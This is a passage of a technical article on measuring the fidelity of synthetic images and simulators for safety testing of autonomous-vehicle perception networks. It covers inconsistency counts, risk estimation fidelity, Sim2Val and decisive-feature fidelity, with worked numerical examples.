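According to the abstract, tuning "enhances the correlation between safety-critical errors in synthetic and real images". The paper gives no correlation coefficient for the experiment, and a lower total of inconsistencies does not guarantee a higher correlation.

Suppose the photographs contain 100 near objects and the network misses 10 of them. Generator A draws everything so clearly that the network misses nothing in its images, which gives 10 false negatives and a total of 10. With generator B, the network misses the same 10 objects and 11 others, which gives 11 false positives and a total of 11. Generator A has the better score, although a test on its images would reveal none of the 10 faults and a test on B's would reveal all of them. The correlation between real and synthetic misses is about 0.65 for B and undefined for A, because A's synthetic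 results never vary.

The example works because the total weights both errors equally, even though false negatives are worse for safety. Cheng and colleagues leave the choice of loss to the user, so a tester could count each false negative five times, and generator A would then score 50 against B's 11. Reporting the two errors separately would be better still, because it would show whether the blurrier settings score better because they reproduce the misses seen in the photographs.

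The example also suggests a minimum standard for the totals in the table. If a generator's images never cause a miss, its total equals the number of near objects that the network misses in the photographs. By this count, a generator whose total is not lower than this number is no better than one whose images reveal no faults. Without the number of real misses, readers cannot tell whether 105 is a good result.

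A total of 105 inconsistencies over 90 images is not low in absolute terms, at about 1.2 per image. The best total for Faster R-CNN on Syn_CN_Depth is 6.6 per image. Some crowded scenes may account for a large share, but a tester could not rely on a single synthetic image from these sets to reproduce the network's result for every near object. The experiment does support the more modest claim that simple filters change how often a detector's mistakes agree on real and synthetic images.

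### When the objects are no longer in the same place

The three sets test only the part of the reality gap that concerns appearance. They are reworked photographs, so the positions of the cars, their sizes and the way one hides another come from the real scene. A simulator has to generate these correctly, and a mistake in any of them could change what the network detects.

The fourth set, Syn_DALLE3, is closer to scenario-based testing in practice. Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT describe each KITTI photograph in a paragraph and condense the paragraph into a scenario description. DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, drew a new picture from each description, and the researchers labelled the objects by hand. They had difficulty controlling how many vehicles appeared and where.

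This made the cell-by-cell comparison unusable. If a photograph has a near car in cell 12 and DALL-E 3 draws it in cell 15, a network that detects the car correctly both times still produces two inconsistencies, one in each cell. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao considered replacing the cells with a single attribute for whether any nearby object is present, but this discards too much information. In the six-car example, the attribute would be 1 for both images and the loss would be 0, despite three disagreements.

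In the end they compared the share of nearby objects that the network misses in each image, which they call the false negative rate, as is usual in object detection. In the six-car example, the network misses two cars in the photograph and one in the synthetic version, so the rates are 33% and 17%. This comparison is possible even when the two images contain different numbers of cars in different places, but it also allows errors to cancel out. If the network had missed two cars in the synthetic image that it detected in the photograph, both rates would be 33%, although the results for four of the six cars would differ.

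Cheng and colleagues give no totals for this set and present it as a direction for further work. Anyone who takes it up will need a different generator, because OpenAI removed DALL-E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. A newer model may place cars more reliably, and the comparison by cells might then work again. Otherwise testers have to rely on rates, which measure how often a network misses nearby objects across many images but cannot establish that any one image is faithful.

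## From matching images to claims about safety on the road

A safety claim eventually needs a failure rate, because approval of a car does not rest on single images. Later work by Cheng, Zhao and other co-authors addresses two problems that comparing one image at a time leaves open. The first is how agreement on test cases relates to the risk of failure on the road. The second is that a network can give the same output for two images while relying on different parts of them.

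### When two estimates of risk are close enough

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Cheng and three co-authors define risk estimation fidelity. They start from the probability that the system fails in a randomly chosen scenario, where each scenario is as likely to be chosen as it is to occur in use. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a near miss.

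Call this probability θʳ on the road and θˢ in the simulator. Both are unknown, so testers estimate them from a limited number of tests. With a hat marking an estimate, a simulator has (ε, α) risk estimation fidelity if

Pr( |θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε ) > 1 − α

With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the two estimates must lie within two percentage points of each other with a probability above 95%. The difference between them has three parts:

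θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ = (θ̂ˢ − θˢ) + (θˢ − θʳ) + (θʳ − θ̂ʳ)

The first and last parts are sampling uncertainty, which depends on the scenarios the testers happened to run and shrinks with more tests. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which testers can reduce only by improving the simulator.

The certification procedure follows this split, which the co-authors illustrate with invented numbers. The testers run 500 scenarios on the road and record 17 near misses, an estimated rate of 0.034. They run 2,000 comparable scenarios in the simulator and record 45, an estimated rate of 0.0225. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.0088. Using a normal distribution centred on the observed difference, the testers calculate a probability of about 0.83 that the two rates are within 0.02 of each other, which is too low for the simulator to pass.

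The testers first add simulated runs, which are easy to produce. With 102 near misses in 4,000 runs, the probability rises to 0.91, which is still too low. They then improve the simulator, and 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs bring the probability just above 0.95. If the simulator had failed again, they would have reported the smallest ε at which it passes. After certification, they run 50,000 simulated scenarios, and once the cars are in service, they repeat the check as road data comes in.

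The simulator passes narrowly. With 57 near misses instead of 58, the probability would have been 0.946. The testers also compare every version with the same 500 road results, so the more versions they try, the more likely it is that one passes by luck.

In this example, certification adds little to what the testers already know about the road. The 50,000 runs contain 1,415 near misses, which puts the simulator's failure rate between 0.027 and 0.030 with 95% confidence. To apply this result to the road, the testers have to add the tolerance ε of 0.02, which raises the upper limit to about 0.050. The 500 road scenarios give the same upper limit without any simulation. A smaller ε would make the simulated runs more informative, but 500 road scenarios are too few to support it. With ε = 0.01, even a simulator with unlimited runs and exactly the same estimate as the road tests would reach a probability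 of only 0.78.

Rare failures are a harder problem. If the system fails in one of every 10,000 road scenarios, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no failures. A simulator whose scenarios are too easy to cause any failures would then match the road data perfectly, with no failures in either. Zhao, Cheng and their co-authors acknowledge that an inaccurate simulator can be certified this way when the sample is small. They would therefore combine the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers developed it, but they leave the method to future work.

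The definition also treats overestimates and underestimates of risk alike. Underestimates are more dangerous, and in the example the simulator shows fewer near misses than the road at every attempt, including the one it passes. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao suggest a later version that would require, say, a 95% probability that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one.

A single failure rate can also hide differences between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. It finds that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can dangerously overestimate the software's reliability. The records come from operation, not simulation, but a failure rate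 measured in simulation loses the same information if it counts needless braking and missed pedestrians alike.

### The same risk from different failures

Suppose testers run 1,000 matched scenarios, each with one nearby object. The system misses the object in 10 scenarios on the road and in 10 different scenarios in simulation.

| | Missed in simulation | Detected in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on the road | 0 | 10 |
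| Detected on the road | 10 | 980 |

Both estimates of the failure probability are 1%, so the simulator passes even with ε = 0.01, although it reproduces none of the road failures. The mismatch shows up under the 2024 measure as 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, or 20 inconsistent predictions. Zhao, Cheng and their co-authors recognise that close estimates can come from very different failures, and do not intend their definition to replace the 2024 ones.

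The two measures use the same errors differently. A false positive is a failure that occurs only in simulation, and a false negative is one that occurs only on the road, so

simulated failures − road failures = false positives − false negatives

The comparison of risk subtracts one kind of error from the other, whereas the 2024 total adds them. If the total is zero, the two failure rates on these scenarios are equal. But equal rates can also occur with any even total up to 20, which is twice the number of failures on each side here.

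Agreement on single cases is therefore the stricter test on a given set of scenarios, but it doesn't make that set representative of real driving. Cheng and colleagues left out repetitive images, which is sensible for a varied test set, but scenes that recur often should count most in a failure rate. They also assume that a generator's score and best settings carry over to scenarios that have no photograph, which they planned to test later.

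Case-by-case agreement can still make an estimate of road risk more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out by how much. The tester runs *n* scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and *k* more in simulation only. The estimate starts from the average road result in the *n* paired scenarios. If those scenarios produced more simulated failures than the larger set did, they were probably harder than usual on the road as well, so the tester lowers the estimate. With the best choice of correction, its variance is

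(1/*n*) · (1 − ρ² · *k*/(*k* + *n*)) · Var(*F*)

where Var(*F*) is the variance of the road result from one scenario to the next, and ρ is the correlation between road and simulated results in the same scenario.

In the example with ten failures on each side, ρ is about −0.01, so the simulation adds almost nothing to the estimate even though its failure rate is exactly right. The imaginary generator B, which reproduced all ten real misses but added 11 false ones, has a ρ of about 0.65 and is more useful. With unlimited simulated runs, about 58 road tests would be as informative as 100 without simulation. The generator's failure rate is more than twice the real one, but this bias cancels out because the correction uses only differences between simulated results. Luo and colleagues stress that such averages are only one part of validation and that rare extremes and known failure modes need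 separate tests.

Testers may be able to predict where two test platforms will agree. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one would give the same result on a scenario, and used the detailed one whenever the classifier predicted disagreement. On average, they found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as when they used that simulator alone. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gain. However, both platforms were simulators, and it may be harder to predict when a simulator will agree with road tests.

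### The same output from different evidence

A network may give the same output on both images of a pair for different reasons. Safaei and colleagues, including Cheng and Zhao, address this problem in a 2025 paper accepted at the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. In their example, a network steers 20 degrees to the left in both images, but it responds to a pedestrian ahead in the real image and to a road sign in the synthetic one. If the generator left out the sign, the network might no longer steer left in the simulation.

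They propose decisive-feature fidelity, which compares the parts of each image on which the output depends. It extends the four definitions from 2024. The paper's reference list gives the 2024 work a wrong title and several wrong authors, so readers could mistake the cited work for a separate study.

The researchers find the decisive parts of an image with a counterfactual explainer, a program that searches for the smallest change that would alter the network's output. The program selects a small set of pixels, called a mask, and fills them with plausible new content. Because the search is partly random, the researchers run it several times and average the masks into a map, with high values where a change matters most. They map each image of a pair independently, reduce each map to a 16-by-16 grid, and calculate the mean squared difference between corresponding cells.

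Suppose the maps of a real image and a synthetic image each have 256 cells, with the value 1 in four cells and 0 in the rest. If the 1s are in different cells in the two maps, eight cells differ by 1, and the distance is 8/256, or about 0.03. A lower distance means higher fidelity. The researchers set the pass threshold at the distance below which 90% or 95% of a reference set of real and synthetic pairs fall. A pass therefore means that a pair's distance is within the range of most reference pairs, whose fidelity could itself be poor.

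They tested the measure on 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some KITTI drives in which the virtual camera follows the path of the real one. The systems under test were a network that predicts a steering angle and two parts of the YOLOP network, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks the lane lines. The table gives the results on the pairs they held back from tuning, with the 95% threshold for comparison.

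| System | Correlation between output agreement and distance | 95% threshold | Reduction in distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 | 0.699 | 0.025 |
| Lane lines | 0.13 | 0.736 | 0.008 |

The correlation would be −1 if the pairs with the best output agreement always had the smallest distances. All three values are close to zero, so output agreement is a poor predictor of the distance. Safaei and colleagues conclude that their measure captures something that is not visible in the outputs. That is plausible, but a measure consisting mostly of noise would also correlate weakly with output agreement.

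For tuning, they trained a small network to choose the image generator's settings for each scene, a more flexible method than the 2024 search over three filters. The training rewarded similarity in appearance, outputs and decisive maps. The reduction for steering was large compared with its threshold, but for lane lines it was only about 1%. Tuning for outputs alone did slightly better on lane lines, even by the decisive-feature measure. In one drivable-area pair, however, tuning for outputs alone cut the output error by 74% while the decisive-feature distance rose by 16%, the kind of divergence the researchers wanted to detect.

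The method is most useful when the synthetic image is meant to copy a real scene. If testers add a hazard, such as a child running into the road, there may be no photograph in which the network should rely on the same evidence. For these cases, the researchers suggest checking whether the evidence the network relies on stays stable across controlled changes or stays within an acceptable range.

A large distance also doesn't show an engineer what to repair. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), which neither Cheng nor Zhao co-wrote, therefore sorts the decisive regions by what they depict. A second network labels the image with 19 categories such as road, building and sky, and the researchers average the decisive map within each category. In the synthetic images, the steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. This gives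 developers a list of things to inspect in the simulator, though labelling mistakes can distort it. Safaei and colleagues describe their thresholds as summaries of one dataset, "not safety guarantees".

### A stricter test finds no gain from tuning

In November 2026, Safaei and colleagues, now including Zhao but not Cheng, reported a follow-up with ten retrained image generators. They trained one solely to reproduce its target images. They trained the other nine with an added reward for matching outputs, decisive maps or categories, using each reward for three generators. On 96 matched pairs, none of the nine had a significantly lower decisive-feature distance than the first after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

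The researchers suggest two possible reasons why the earlier improvement did not recur. In 2025 they adjusted a generator's settings, whereas in 2026 they retrained its weights, which may be harder to do with this kind of signal. The new test also required the geometry of each pair to match more closely. Since both changed at once, they cannot tell which change was responsible.

The two studies also use different baselines and explainers. The 2025 reductions are relative to untuned Virtual KITTI 2 images, so they combine the effects of all three rewards. The 2026 baseline had already learned to reproduce its targets, which makes it a better test of what the extra rewards contribute. The 2026 explainer alters pixel values directly instead of masking and refilling them, so the two studies measure slightly different distances.

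The follow-up offers better evidence that the measure can detect a change in what a network relies on. The researchers retrained a copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the top left of the image. They trained a second copy with the same kind of patch but made its brightness uninformative, so this copy had to keep using the road. For 60 new images, they set the patch's brightness to encode the original network's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original's output equally well.

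The decisive maps differed between the copy that relied on the patch and the copy that used the road. The share of the map's weight inside the patch was 3.5 times what chance would give for the first copy and 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's decisive-feature distance from the original network was also about twice as large as the second's. This is good evidence that the measure responds to more than noise, but the maps are blurry. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so 3.5 times chance is only about 17% of the map's weight, even though the first copy relied almost entirely on the patch.

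The control covers only the steering network, because a similar construction did not work for the other two systems. It also compares different networks on the same images, whereas a fidelity test compares one network on different images. In a preliminary trial closer to a fidelity test, the researchers planted false cues in synthetic images and found no significant response. They attribute this to the simplified explainer they used.

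The measure depends strongly on the choice of explainer for two of the three systems. When the researchers recalculated the distances with a second explainer, the new rankings of the image pairs correlated with the original ones at 0.87 for the drivable area, but at only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. A steering pair that looks faithful with one explainer may look unfaithful with the other. The researchers therefore treat the measure as a way to screen large numbers of images, not as a precise score for each generator.

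The screen flagged 426 of 2,880 comparisons in which the synthetic image looked close to its target and gave similar outputs, but the decisive evidence had shifted. That is 14.8%, compared with the 13.5% expected if apparent fidelity and the shift in evidence were unrelated. The number of flagged cases alone is therefore weak evidence of a systematic problem, though the individual cases may still be worth inspecting.

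Safaei and colleagues conclude from these results that a bad score "can block, prioritize, or explain simulation evidence", while a good one removes only one reason for doubt and does not establish safety. Their caution about good scores is well founded, since even identical evidence can lead to the same dangerous mistake. Bad scores also need caution where explainers disagree, and the researchers recommend reviewing such cases by hand.

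Neither the 2025 study nor the November 2026 follow-up reran the 2024 safety-aware measure or tested the detection of cars or pedestrians. It is therefore unknown whether pairs with a large decisive-feature distance also produce more false negatives.
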